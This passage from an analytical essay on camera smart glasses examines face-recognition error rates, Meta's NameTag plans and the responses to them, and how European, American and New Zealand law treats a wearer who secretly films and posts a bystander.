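A face looks different depending on light, angle and age, so two photos of one person never give identical faceprints. The software can only check whether a similarity score passes a threshold, which the maker chooses. If the threshold is low, the glasses will sometimes give a stranger someone else's name, which is a false match. Raising it makes false matches rarer, but the glasses miss more of the people they should recognise.

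What the wearer learns depends mostly on the gallery.

| Gallery | Whom the wearer can identify | How those people got into it |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer's contacts | People the wearer has met and saved | The wearer saved them, perhaps without asking |
| A social network's members | Members, including total strangers | They joined to share pictures with friends |
| The whole web | Anyone whose face appears online near a name | A newspaper, employer, club or friend posted a picture |

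A man who has never opened a social media account won't be in the second gallery, unless the company also keeps faceprints of people who appear in its members' photos. He can't easily stay out of the third, because other people decide whether to post his picture.

Storing the gallery on the phone doesn't limit it to contacts, though makers often present this as a safeguard. If each of the 2,048 numbers in a faceprint takes four bytes, a faceprint takes about 8 kilobytes and 500 contacts take 4 megabytes. A million strangers would take about 8 gigabytes, and many phones have that much free space. The gallery would have to sit on a server only at around a billion faces, or 8 terabytes.

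### How often the name would be wrong

Suppose face recognition software has a false match rate of f, meaning that it wrongly matches a share f of all pairs of different people. If a gallery holds N people and the errors are independent, the chance that the software gives a stranger a wrong name is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when N × f is small. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 500, N × f is 0.005, so about one stranger in 200 gets a wrong name.

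The next table shows how many wrong people's faceprints would pass the threshold, on average, each time the glasses scan one stranger's face. Both rates in the table are illustrative.

| People in the gallery | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (contacts) | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 50,000 (a large university) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion (a social network) | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition software, compares algorithms at these same two rates on different sets of photos. At 1 in 1,000,000, the best algorithms miss well under 1% of pairs of visa photos that show the same person. But people sit still for visa photos, while a camera on a moving head will catch faces in profile and in bad light.

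False match rates also differ between demographic groups. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that these rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and many algorithms did worst on African and East Asian faces. Some algorithms showed no detectable difference when searching a gallery. If a wearer and her contacts belong to a group for which the rate is ten times higher, the glasses would give the wrong name to about one stranger in 20 from that group instead of one in 200.

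Even a contacts-only feature would be much less reliable in a crowd of strangers than among friends. Suppose it recognises 95% of contacts (another invented figure) and the rate is 1 in 100,000. At a dinner with ten friends and two strangers, the glasses would give about 9.5 right names and 0.01 wrong ones. In a railway station with 1,000 strangers and one friend, they would give about five wrong names and one right one. A blind man who trusted the feature there might greet a stranger as his sister or tell them something private.

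With a billion faces in the gallery, getting back to one wrong name per 200 strangers by threshold alone would require a false match rate of 5 in a trillion. The feature could still be useful despite the thousand false candidates, because the right person usually scores higher than the lookalikes. In NIST's 2018 tests, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photos, mostly posed ones. Picking the highest score fails when the stranger isn't in the gallery, because that score then belongs to somebody else.

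Face recognition errors give a bystander little protection from a determined wearer, who can look through ten candidates and pick the one who lives nearby. Errors can also direct abuse at someone who was never there, if viewers of a humiliating clip put the wrong name to the woman in it.

### What Google and Facebook held back

Google had face recognition software before it had glasses to put it in. In 2011 its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had decided not to release the software because people could use it in very bad ways. In 2013 Google announced that it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass until it had strong privacy protections in place, a condition that Google itself could later decide it had met.

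Facebook once used face recognition to scan members' photos and suggest whom to tag. In November 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion faceprints. The EFF puts Meta's settlements over face recognition at nearly $7 billion, but $5 billion of that was a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over privacy in general, in which face recognition was one allegation among others. The two cases specifically about faces, in Illinois and Texas, cost Meta a total of $2.05 billion, and the Texas settlement came almost three years after the shutdown.

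The deletion left Meta able to bring face recognition back. Its announcement allowed for a "narrow set of use cases", and Weeks writes in *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted* that the company kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system. A company that still has the algorithm, the photos and the names can compute the faceprints again. By January 2026, a little over four years after the deletion, one of Meta's apps contained parts of a new system.

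### What two students showed

A maker's refusal also doesn't stop other people from adding face recognition, as Stephen Balaban had shown with Glass. A few days after Mark Zuckerberg promoted the Ray-Ban Meta glasses at a conference in September 2024, two Harvard students revealed that they had used a pair to identify strangers. Their project, I-XRAY, which WBUR's *Dox Glasses* (2025) covers, combined glasses that anyone could buy with existing online services to find strangers' names and, for some people, details such as a home address. In their video, the students greeted people they had never met as if they were acquaintances. They said they wanted to warn the public, and they did not release the software.

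I-XRAY was a demonstration, so it can't show how often the method would fail. A phone photo would also have worked with the same services, but with the glasses the stranger didn't notice the camera, and the wearer could get the name while they were still talking, which is when a con artist needs it. Meta could not have prevented this by leaving face recognition out of its own product, because the matching happened elsewhere. Leaving it out would still keep the ability from the millions of wearers who would never assemble such a system.

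One commenter on the blog Schneier on Security (2024) shared the alarm but wondered how attractive a milder version would be, with glasses that could remind you who someone at a party was in time to say hello.

### NameTag, from the memo to the lawsuit

Meta was by then working on something similar, under the internal name NameTag. In February 2026 the New York Times reported from internal documents that Meta might launch face recognition on its glasses within the year. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), one memo proposed releasing it during a "dynamic political environment", when privacy and civil liberties groups would be busy with other concerns. Meta replied that it was "still thinking through options". Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* also quotes a Meta statement that its competitors offered this type of product and "we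 do not".

The memo helped bring about the opposition Meta had hoped to avoid. On the day of the report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate. In March, 64 organisations opposed the plan in a letter that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published. Senators Markey, Wyden and Merkley wrote to Zuckerberg the same month with questions about consent and biometric data. By 13 April, more than 70 groups had signed a letter led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urging Meta to halt the plan and publicly disavow it, according to EPIC (2026).

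On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already in the Meta AI app, which is used with the glasses and had been downloaded more than 50 million times. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, describes three AI models on the phone, one to find faces, one to crop them and one to compute the faceprints. The app would then have checked the faceprints against those stored on the phone and alerted the wearer to a match. A May version called the feature "Connections" and invited wearers to "remember the people you met". WIRED also found that the app was set up to crop, index and store the faces it failed to recognise.

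The feature was not switched on for customers, but the EFF independently confirmed that the code existed. It also reports that another researcher added a face to the app's gallery and the glasses then detected that face. The EFF overstated the code's reach when it wrote that Meta had deployed it to millions of "always-on surveillance glasses". The code was in the phone app, and the glasses normally film on command. Meta had also sold far fewer than 50 million pairs, so most phones with the app probably had no glasses to use the code with.

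Meta's answers did not fit together well. Its spokesman Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features and said nothing had shipped to consumers. Meta also said it was "not building a central face database". Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, wrote that Meta couldn't explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". On the most favourable reading, he meant that no customer could use it, which was true. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Meta declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, including how long the app would keep the faces of people it didn't recognise and whether it would ever send them to Meta.

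An update on 5 June, the day after the report, removed nearly all of the code, including the folder for unrecognised faces. Stone then described the feature as "purely exploratory". Meta didn't say whether it had planned the removal before the report, though the timing makes an earlier plan hard to believe. Writing for the EFF, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) welcomed the removal in *VICTORY* but warned that deleting the code didn't mean Meta had permanently changed its mind. They noted that Meta would not say whether it planned to bring NameTag back, or what it had done with any data from internal testing.

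Their caution proved justified within five weeks. In July Bosworth told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Meta was considering the feature. As he described it, the glasses would name only people the wearer had met while wearing them, and the faceprints would stay encrypted on the wearer's device. Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (2026) reports the interview and calls Meta's June denials untrue. Its headline slightly overstates the news, since Bosworth confirmed only an intention to explore the feature.

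A Meta patent filing that appeared on 13 August went beyond name tags. Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, describes a system that recognises who is in view, makes a clip whenever one of them does something, and assembles a highlight reel of, for example, a dinner party. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the filing is weak evidence of a plan, but it does show that Meta's engineers had considered recording what each person did as well as who was there.

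In September, two parents and their children filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to develop NameTag without consent. Sumsub (2026) reports that the complaint also covers images of people with no account. Meta told WIRED that the suit is "without merit and misrepresents" its work. Even if the allegation is true, training the software on someone's photo doesn't add that person to a gallery. Training teaches the model to tell faces apart in general, but the model needs a separate list of faceprints and names to identify anyone.

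In an October letter about the glasses, Wyden and Markey gave Meta until 25 November to answer. Meta has not committed to releasing NameTag or to dropping it.

### Who would gain from it

Bosworth says the most common request Meta hears from blind people is to know who is in the room. He says they want to identify only people they know, not search a worldwide database. A sighted person can look up to see who has come in, but a blind person has to wait for a voice or ask. Hearing the name spoken quietly into the ear would remove this small dependence, which recurs many times a day. In March, the three senators acknowledged that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users" (Senator Markey's office, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026).

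Bosworth also described a group of veterans with traumatic brain injuries who struggle with memory and wanted to know whom they were talking to and how they knew that person. Face recognition would be similarly useful to people with prosopagnosia, a condition that prevents them from recognising faces, sometimes even those of relatives. By common estimates, about 2% of people have some form of it. Phones already let blind people label friends' faces in their photos, but taking out a phone to identify someone at the door is slow and conspicuous.

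Bosworth's last example is what Meta calls "the cocktail party problem", the embarrassment of forgetting the name of someone you have met. This use is a convenience, and it would have by far the most users. Meta's case is strongest for a small group with a serious need, but wearers who want to avoid an awkward moment would generate most of the faceprints. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked whether it was building NameTag for blind and low-vision users, so Bosworth's emphasis on them in July was new.

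A company could offer face recognition only to the people who need it, for example as an accessibility setting. It would then have to either demand proof of disability, which is intrusive, or trust the wearer, which would let anyone switch it on.

### Who would be exposed

The ACLU coalition's letter lists stalkers, scammers, abusers and federal agents among those who could silently identify people. Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses* quotes an ACLU petition that names immigrants, LGBTQIA+ people, protesters and survivors of domestic violence among those at risk. According to the EFF, federal immigration agents already carry a face recognition app on their phones, so glasses would add less to their abilities than to a private stalker's. Most people's main defence against a private wearer is that he doesn't know who they are.

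Naming people in public would also remove most of the obscurity they still have after being filmed. A man leaving an addiction clinic would have to assume that every visit was public if any passer-by could learn his name by looking at him. The senators argued in their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that routine scanning of this kind is incompatible with democracy. The clearest example is a demonstration, where people who would march as part of a crowd might stay at home if onlookers could identify each of them.

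Even people with nothing to hide can object that they haven't consented. The glasses have to compute a faceprint of someone in view before they can check whether that person is in the gallery. The EFF concludes that Meta "cannot possibly obtain consent from everyone", least of all from people who don't use its products. Meta's 2019 settlement required "affirmative express consent" before it ran face recognition on its users (Gizmodo, 2026), but a stranger in the street may not be a user. Several American states also restrict companies' use of biometric data.

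### Whether a gallery of contacts escapes the objections

Limiting the gallery to the wearer's contacts answers the most serious objections to face recognition. The glasses couldn't name a stranger passing a clinic or help a con artist greet a stranger as a friend. At a march, a wearer could identify only people she already knows. If the gallery stays limited, the harm is far smaller than with a gallery of a billion faces.

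Some of the harm comes from acquaintances, though. The man leaving the clinic may care far more about his manager finding out than about what strangers think. His manager, looking at her phone across the street, would probably miss him unless her glasses announced her contacts. Abusers also tend to know their victims. A violent man could have saved his former partner's face while they lived together, and years later his glasses could pick her out of a crowd he was only half watching.

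A person can also become a contact without agreeing to it. In Bosworth's account, a person might introduce himself, or the wearer might tell the glasses, "okay, this is David, remember this person". David may not know that the wearer has stored his faceprint, and he has no way to delete it. A better rule would require David to approve this on his own phone. That would be easy for a blind woman's friends and family, who would be glad to help. Guests at a cocktail party might find the request odd, and a wearer who would rather not ask them has some reason to think they would refuse.

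The glasses would still compute a faceprint of everyone in view. If the software deletes the unmatched ones within a second and nothing leaves the phone, a stranger loses almost nothing. But the code WIRED found was built to keep the faces it couldn't recognise. Such a feature could name them later, once the wearer learned who they were, and the gallery would then include people she had only walked past.

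The gallery could also grow through updates from Meta. According to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, WIRED reported that the list of faceprints on the phone was configured to receive them. Meta could send each wearer the faceprints of her Facebook friends without breaking its promise not to build a central database, but it would have to compute them somewhere first. It could then add friends of friends or people with public accounts without any new technology.

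Wearers might also want to share galleries, for example among the staff of a shop or the members of a club. In a city of one million people where 1% own the glasses and each owner has saved 500 residents, there would be 10,000 galleries. If each gallery were a random selection of residents, the chance that a given resident was in none of them would be (1 − 500/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 0.7%, so the pooled galleries would identify more than 99% of the city. Real contacts overlap and cluster, so the true share would be lower, but it would still be far more people than anyone knows.

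Makers can close most of these routes. They can require each contact to confirm, delete unmatched faceprints at once, and stop the app from accepting faceprints from a server or other wearers. They can also make the glasses look for a match only when the wearer asks, which would spare the strangers in the railway station from being checked and prevent most of the wrong names there.

Outsiders could check some of this by examining the app, as WIRED and the EFF did when they found NameTag. They could learn whether a new version keeps strangers' faces or gets faceprints from a server. But such checks can come late, since the public learned only in June of code that had begun to arrive in January.

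## Checking what existing law already reaches

The fourth premise of the case for a halt is that nothing can reduce the harm enough. Whether that is true depends on the law as well as on design, because some wearers would misuse even well-designed glasses. If courts and regulators can already stop the worst uses, there is less reason to halt sales.

Suppose a man in a café uses his glasses to film the woman at the next table for 30 seconds while she tells a friend about a quarrel with her boss. He posts the clip publicly with a joke as the caption. The clip isn't sexual and he never speaks to her, so a prosecutor would consider it much less serious than the French cases. Whether he has broken a law depends mostly on where the café is.

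| Place | Filming her | Posting the clip |
|---|---|---|
| EU generally | Probably outside the GDPR if he keeps the clip to himself, though regulators differ | Unlawful in nearly all cases without her consent |
| Germany | Also a crime if he records a private conversation | Also a crime without her consent, with some exceptions |
| Netherlands | Possibly a crime, though the offence suits fixed cameras better | As in the rest of the EU |
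| United States | Legal, except perhaps for the sound | Usually legal |
| New Zealand | Usually legal | Usually legal, unless it is "highly offensive" or causes serious harm |

### Where the household exemption ends

A video of an identifiable person is personal data, so the GDPR, the EU's main law on such data, would normally cover it. But the law does not apply to people who handle data for purely personal or domestic purposes. Whether the man owes the woman anything under the GDPR depends on whether this household exemption covers him.

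In the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, agreed that a wearer who shares a video only with a friend or relative stays within the exemption. The exemption does not cover someone who posts the video on a public account or films for professional or political purposes. The EU's Court of Justice had already refused it to people who publish. In 2003 the court applied data protection law to a Swedish church volunteer who described her colleagues on a web page, and in 2019 to a Latvian man who filmed officers in a police station and put the video on YouTube. The court added that the Latvian man might count as a journalist, for whom the rules are lighter, so European law leaves some room for people who film the police.

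It is less clear whether the woman has any rights before the man posts the clip. In 2014 the same court ruled on a Czech homeowner whose security camera also covered the footpath outside. He used the recordings only to help police find the people who had attacked his house, but the court held that monitoring a public space was not purely personal. Luxembourg's data protection authority similarly expects the GDPR to cover a wearer who films passers-by in the street with camera glasses. The EDPB prefers to judge case by case. If Luxembourg is right, a tourist who films a busy square has much the same duties as a shop with a security camera, and hardly any tourist could fulfil them. The board's approach is more workable, but it probably gives the woman no claim under the GDPR while the clip stays on the man's phone.

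News reports differ about what the Dutch regulator, the AP, meant by "almost always prohibited". Hart van Nederland applied the phrase to violating bystanders' privacy in general. Groot (2026), in *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?*, a guide for people who have been secretly filmed, reported it as a warning about sharing the images. Groot's version fits better with Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026), which reported that the AP accepted some exceptions for personal use but insisted that privacy rules apply once a wearer shares or publishes the images. The AP's position is therefore narrower than a prohibition on filming others.

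Once the man posts the clip, the GDPR treats him as a controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. He needs a legal ground for using it. The woman didn't consent, and the other plausible ground, a "legitimate interest" that outweighs hers, is a poor fit for a joke at her expense. He also has to tell her what he is doing with the clip, and normally delete it if she objects. She can claim compensation, although courts often award little. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people whose Facebook data strangers had collected in bulk.

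National laws on image rights may give her a simpler claim. In Luxembourg, a photographer generally needs consent from anyone who is the main subject of a picture, even in a public place, and the subject can ask a civil court for damages or an order to stop. The country's criminal law on private recordings wouldn't help her because it covers only places closed to the public.

### What the maker answers for

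A maker such as Meta can leave the wearer responsible for a video that never leaves his phone, but not for pictures that its own servers analyse. The GDPR still covers companies that provide the means of processing personal data for personal use. The EDPB considers an AI provider a controller when, for example, it analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer a question. The company then has its own duty to inform those people and should not rely on wearers to do it.

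The legal duty to warn bystanders falls most clearly on Meta when the assistant uses the camera, but on newer models the recording light stays off during that use. The light comes on when the wearer saves a video, but Meta may never receive the footage and so may not be its controller. The GDPR requires controllers to build privacy into their systems but only encourages manufacturers to do so. A maker whose glasses kept everything on the wearer's devices could sell them with a poor light and have a reasonable argument that the GDPR did not apply to it.

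Lawyers also disagree about whether a wearer may send a stranger's image to the maker of the glasses. Vonne Laan, a privacy lawyer whom Groot interviewed, said that wearers may film for personal use but may not share recognisable images of others with parties such as the manufacturer. On that reading, translating a menu with the woman in view would break the rule. The EDPB treats translation in a private context as personal use and places the duties on the provider. Placing them there seems fairer, since few wearers know where the picture goes.

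Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, noted that the board's statement does not bind any company or name a manufacturer. He also reported the board's view that consent from bystanders is difficult to obtain and that a legitimate interest in AI training would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate". Changes to the GDPR could soon make legitimate interest easier to rely on. Soares reports that member states back amendments that would explicitly recognise it as a ground for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object.

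Under Article 5(3) of another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, a company needs the user's consent before it stores information on a connected device or reads information from it, unless this is necessary for a service the user asked for. According to the CNIL's G7 compendium, smart glasses count as such a device. But the user is the wearer, so if he agrees to share his pictures with Meta, Article 5(3) gives the bystanders in them no say.

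### Faceprints and the AI Act

Under the GDPR, an ordinary photo of the woman becomes biometric data only when software processes it to identify her. The law prohibits that processing unless she gives explicit consent or another narrow exception applies. A company that ran the matching on its own servers would therefore need a justification for everyone in view. A wearer who kept a gallery of friends on his phone might claim the household exemption for himself, and the company might argue that it never processed the faceprints. No court has settled whether that argument works for glasses.

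The EU's AI Act adds less protection for bystanders than its reputation suggests. It bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage, so a maker could not lawfully offer a database built that way. Its best-known ban, on identifying people in public spaces in real time, applies only to law enforcement. Software that identifies people at a distance without their involvement generally counts as high-risk, which places duties on its suppliers but doesn't forbid it. The act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on users. The man in the café needed no AI to film the woman and post the clip, so the act doesn't help her.

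### Germany's ban on disguised recorders

Germany already has something close to a product ban. Section 8 of its law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services bans any transmitting device that is disguised as another object or hidden in an everyday one, if the device is particularly suited to recording people secretly and intended for that purpose. The ban covers making, selling, importing and owning such devices. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the rule, applied an earlier version of it to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and a wireless connection, and told parents to destroy the doll.

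A camera inside a Ray-Ban frame seems at least as well disguised as a microphone inside a doll. The agency has still allowed the mainstream glasses to stay on sale, because it reads the law to mean that filming isn't secret if the device signals it to people nearby. On that reading, the glasses' legality depends on their recording light, so Hamburg's tests of the Ray-Ban Meta give the agency good reason to look again. The agency's strongest reason to leave the glasses alone is the word "intended" in the law, because Meta can argue that it designed them for holidays and phone calls.

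The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has asked for a wider ban. Wording one would be difficult because a phone in a shirt pocket can also film secretly, and the present law avoids banning phones by covering only disguised devices. Removing the law's test of intention but keeping the disguise requirement would cover the glasses but not phones. But the ban also applies to ownership, so this change would make offenders of everyone who had bought a pair legally, unless legislators exempted them or gave them time to hand the glasses in.

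Germany's criminal code also applies to the man in the café. Secretly recording a private conversation carries up to three years in prison. A separate law makes it a crime to publish a person's picture without consent, with exceptions for news and for people who appear only incidentally. In both cases, prosecutors generally act only if the victim files a complaint, so she would first have to find the clip.

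The consumer federation vzbv went to court over the glasses in November 2026. It doesn't need to find the woman first, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in an earlier dispute between vzbv and Meta, that national law may let consumer groups sue over GDPR violations without a request from any particular victim. This may be the most useful rule in European law for a harm that victims rarely notice.

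### The Amsterdam hearing

Three Dutch organisations are trying the same approach. The Consumers' Association (Consumentenbond) joined Offlimits, which campaigns against online abuse, and The Firewall, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Offlimits and The Firewall wrote to Meta on 29 September demanding that it withdraw the glasses. Meta didn't respond, and the groups began summary proceedings, in which a judge can order provisional measures within weeks. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) reported that the case relies on Dutch criminal laws against photographing and filming people without consent.

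The Dutch offence the groups rely on punishes covert filming in places open to the public, but legislators wrote it for cameras installed for that purpose, and it is doubtful whether glasses on a face qualify. The groups also rely on the GDPR, which suits the parts of their claim about Meta's servers.

Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026) summarised the main demand as an end to sales for as long as wearers can film secretly, which sounds like a halt to sales of the glasses in their current form. The list in The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril* goes further. The groups want to ban the sale in the Netherlands of glasses that can record people unnoticed without their explicit prior consent, and they don't accept a small white light as a solution. Meta would also have to change the pairs it has already sold so that they record only with such consent, or with the parents' consent for children.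 A light can't obtain consent, so for ordinary use in public the demand comes close to a full halt. The groups would accept an exception for people with poor sight who use audio descriptions on medical advice, as long as their glasses can't record.

The groups also make demands about images and sound of people living in the Netherlands. They want Meta to stop processing this material without a valid legal ground, stop training AI on it, and stop sending it to countries outside Europe with weak privacy protection. These demands look stronger to me than the sales ban, because they concern Meta's own conduct and closely match the EDPB's statement. A judge could grant them without banning sales of the glasses.

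The judge heard the case on 26 November. According to DutchNews' *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (2026), Meta argued that it didn't design the glasses for secret filming and can't be responsible for misuse, and that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator. The last point has some force, because the AP opposes an outright ban and the Dutch cabinet saw no reason for a general one in September. The Firewall replies that it had to sue because regulators don't enforce existing laws. This is partly because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish regulator leads GDPR cases against the company. The AP can act alone only in urgent cases, and then for no more than three months.

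The parties also dispute face recognition. Meta told the court that nobody can use the glasses for it. Two days after the hearing, The Firewall's *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt* replied that people can do so fairly easily. Each side may be partly right, since Meta's software doesn't currently name strangers, but the Harvard students did it with other companies' services. The Firewall expects a ruling on 10 December. The losing side can appeal, and the group is preparing for a long legal fight.

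### Filming and posting in the United States

In most American states, the man in the café probably broke no law by filming. Constitutional protection for speech covers a good deal of recording in public, and American courts have rarely recognised a right of privacy there. The café's owner can tell him to stop or leave, but that protects the woman only if someone notices him filming.

Sound is different because the federal Wiretap Act restricts secret recording of conversations. In most states one participant's consent is enough, but the Atlantic Council counts 11 that require everyone's. Where one person's consent is enough, a man who films a woman he approaches can supply that consent himself. The man in the café was not part of the conversation he recorded, so the federal law could in principle apply to him. The woman would have to show that she reasonably expected nobody to pick up her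 words, which is difficult at a table a metre from a stranger. If she succeeded, she could claim at least $10,000.

State voyeurism laws punish people who secretly film intimate parts of the body, or who film in places such as changing rooms. Prosecutors have used such laws against the man accused of filming children at a Boston pond. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that he faced 69 further charges in September and pleaded not guilty. Witnesses said he had used both a phone and the glasses. The case shows that existing law can reach the gravest misuse, but people at the pond helped police by noticing and confronting him, and the woman in the café probably wouldn't get that help.

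Posting the clip is usually legal too. Federal law largely shields the platform from liability for what its users post. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but a clip of a woman drinking coffee isn't an intimate image. She would have a better claim if the man used the clip to sell something, such as a course on seduction, because many states let people sue over commercial use of their likeness.

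Illinois offers much stronger protection once software computes a faceprint. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent first and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law doesn't cover ordinary photos, so it would apply to a feature like NameTag but not to the café clip. The Atlantic Council asks whether such laws apply at all when faceprints never leave the device. An Illinois appeals court partly answered this in 2022, when it rejected a claim against Apple because the faceprints stayed on the owners' own phones. But those owners had chosen to use the feature, unlike a stranger in front of a pair of glasses.

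American plaintiffs have mostly sued Meta. A class action in California, described in the CNIL's compendium, alleges that the company failed to disclose that contractors review footage from the glasses. The proposed class action in Illinois concerns the development of NameTag. Another suit has more than 70 plaintiffs, including both users of the glasses and people the glasses recorded. Wearers can at least show that they bought the glasses and relied on what Meta told them, but a bystander has to prove that a particular pair recorded her and that she suffered an injury the law recognises.

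Few of the pending bills would help her. Pennsylvania's bill on recording indicators would give her no remedy if the wearer hid the light. Congress came closest to a relevant law in 2020 with a national biometric bill, which stalled in a Senate committee. According to the Atlantic Council, that bill dealt mainly with the relationship between the company and the device's user. The council also warns that some broader federal proposals could override stronger laws in Illinois and California.

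### New Zealand's exception for personal use

New Zealand's Privacy Act exempts personal and domestic use, as the GDPR does, but posting a clip publicly doesn't automatically end the New Zealand exemption. Michael Webster, the country's Privacy Commissioner, says it ends when someone collects, uses or shares information in a way that is "highly offensive". Relevant factors include how the person filmed, how sensitive the information is and how vulnerable the subject is. Disabling the warning light could count against the wearer. Webster suggests that wearers ask whether an onlooker would find the recording creepy.

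By that standard, the man in the café is probably acting lawfully when he films, and may be even when he posts a mild joke. If commenters start to abuse the woman, she can report it to Netsafe, an online safety organisation, and the Harmful Digital Communications Act may apply. Secret intimate filming is a crime. Webster agrees that the framework should be reviewed, including whether the personal exception is too wide and whether makers have enough of a duty to design for privacy. His test matches ordinary moral judgement better than the GDPR's line between private and public sharing, but it makes it harder for wearers and victims to predict who would win a case.

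### Whether existing laws are enough

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that governments don't need special rules for the glasses. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, points out that all 50 states have laws on recording conversations and that earlier cameras caused similar alarm. She thinks demands for new regulation are premature and lists a German complaint against the glasses among "reactionary calls". To deal with wearers who get around the recording light, she proposes acting against the accessories they use, much as American law prohibits radar jammers and many states prohibit covers that hide licence plates from toll cameras.

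The Atlantic Council argues that the laws Ambrose relies on leave out bystanders, and it is plainly right about the café clip. Recording laws cover sound, while video in public mostly falls outside privacy law. Ambrose also suggests that HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, could provide a framework for glasses in hospitals. But as the council notes, HIPAA applies only to organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers, so it wouldn't stop a visitor from filming in a waiting room.

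It also makes a more troubling argument, that bystanders' legal protection could weaken over time. American privacy law often depends on what people can reasonably expect, and the council cites an Indiana court that foresaw those expectations shrinking as cameras spread. If so, bystanders' claims will weaken as Meta sells more glasses, and if a legislature waits for evidence of widespread harm, courts may by then regard that harm as normal.

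Ambrose's position is closer to the council's than it looks. Her plan for the accessories would need new rules, since existing bans on jammers and plate covers don't mention lamps on glasses. She also supports a comprehensive federal privacy law, but she disagrees with the council about whether it should single out the glasses.

Neither side says enough about enforcement, which matters as much as what the law prohibits. Even in the EU, where posting the clip is almost certainly unlawful, the man will face a penalty only if the woman finds the clip, someone can identify him, and a court or regulator sees the case through. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances of these are 10%, 50% and 20%. He then has a 1% chance of a penalty (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), and a fine of €5,000 would cost him €50 on average. If he expects to earn more than that per clip, the fine alone won't deter him.

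Groot's guide acknowledges that detection is the hardest part. That difficulty would also limit the right to deletion that the Atlantic Council wants for all Americans. Even if a woman suspected she had been filmed and asked Meta to delete every image of her, her request would create a problem, because the company might have to compute her faceprint to find them.

Proof is easier once she has the clip, since the man has published evidence against himself. She may still not know his name, and she would struggle to show that he covered the light or that the glasses sent her image to a server. Police can sometimes get that evidence by seizing the glasses, but they are unlikely to do so over a joke in a café.

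Staff time and legal fees then determine which cases are pursued. *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* (Van Trigt, 2026) reports that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before. If each took four hours, that would be 54,000 hours, the full-time work of about 32 people, before anyone opened a serious investigation. Few people would pay a lawyer to pursue compensation of €100.

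Cases against makers avoid most of these problems. Meta is easy to identify, and a regulator can buy a pair of its glasses and test them without waiting for a victim. Hamburg's regulator did this for a 53-page technical report in September and, according to Rijo, also found empty database tables related to faces in the Meta AI app. One order against a maker can change every pair sold in a country. The best part of Ambrose's proposal is that the law could act against sellers of light-blocking accessories in the same way, since they have to advertise to find customers.

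A maker has far more money for its defense than a man with an Instagram account, though. In *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, written for The Firewall on the morning of the Amsterdam hearing, Smit (2026) expected to face about nine lawyers for Meta and EssilorLuxottica. The rules that would bind a maker most directly are also the least certain, since the EDPB's statement is not binding and Germany's agency has so far accepted the light.

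## Setting rules for places and relying on social norms

The woman in the café could turn to the law only after she had found the clip and the man who posted it. The café's owner can act before a clip exists by asking customers to take off camera glasses when they come in. Nobody has to prove that the man filmed her. Rules can also suit the setting, in line with Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, so a clinic can forbid what a football stadium allows. A customer who dislikes the camera can complain to the manager instead of confronting a stranger. If rules like this and ordinary manners kept the harm small, the fourth premise of the case for a halt would fail.

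### Courts, schools and pubs in 2026

Courts have gone furthest, partly because they already banned recording. Barry (2026), in *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities*, told New York's administrative judges that from 20 July nobody could enter a state courthouse with eyewear or headwear that can record sound or video. The ban includes prescription pairs and applies to lawyers, witnesses, relatives and the courts' own employees. Owners must hand the glasses to uniformed staff, who keep them until the owner leaves. Next Reality's *New York Smart Glasses Courthouse Ban* reports that the rule covers more than 1,240 courts and that New York is the first US state to adopt one.

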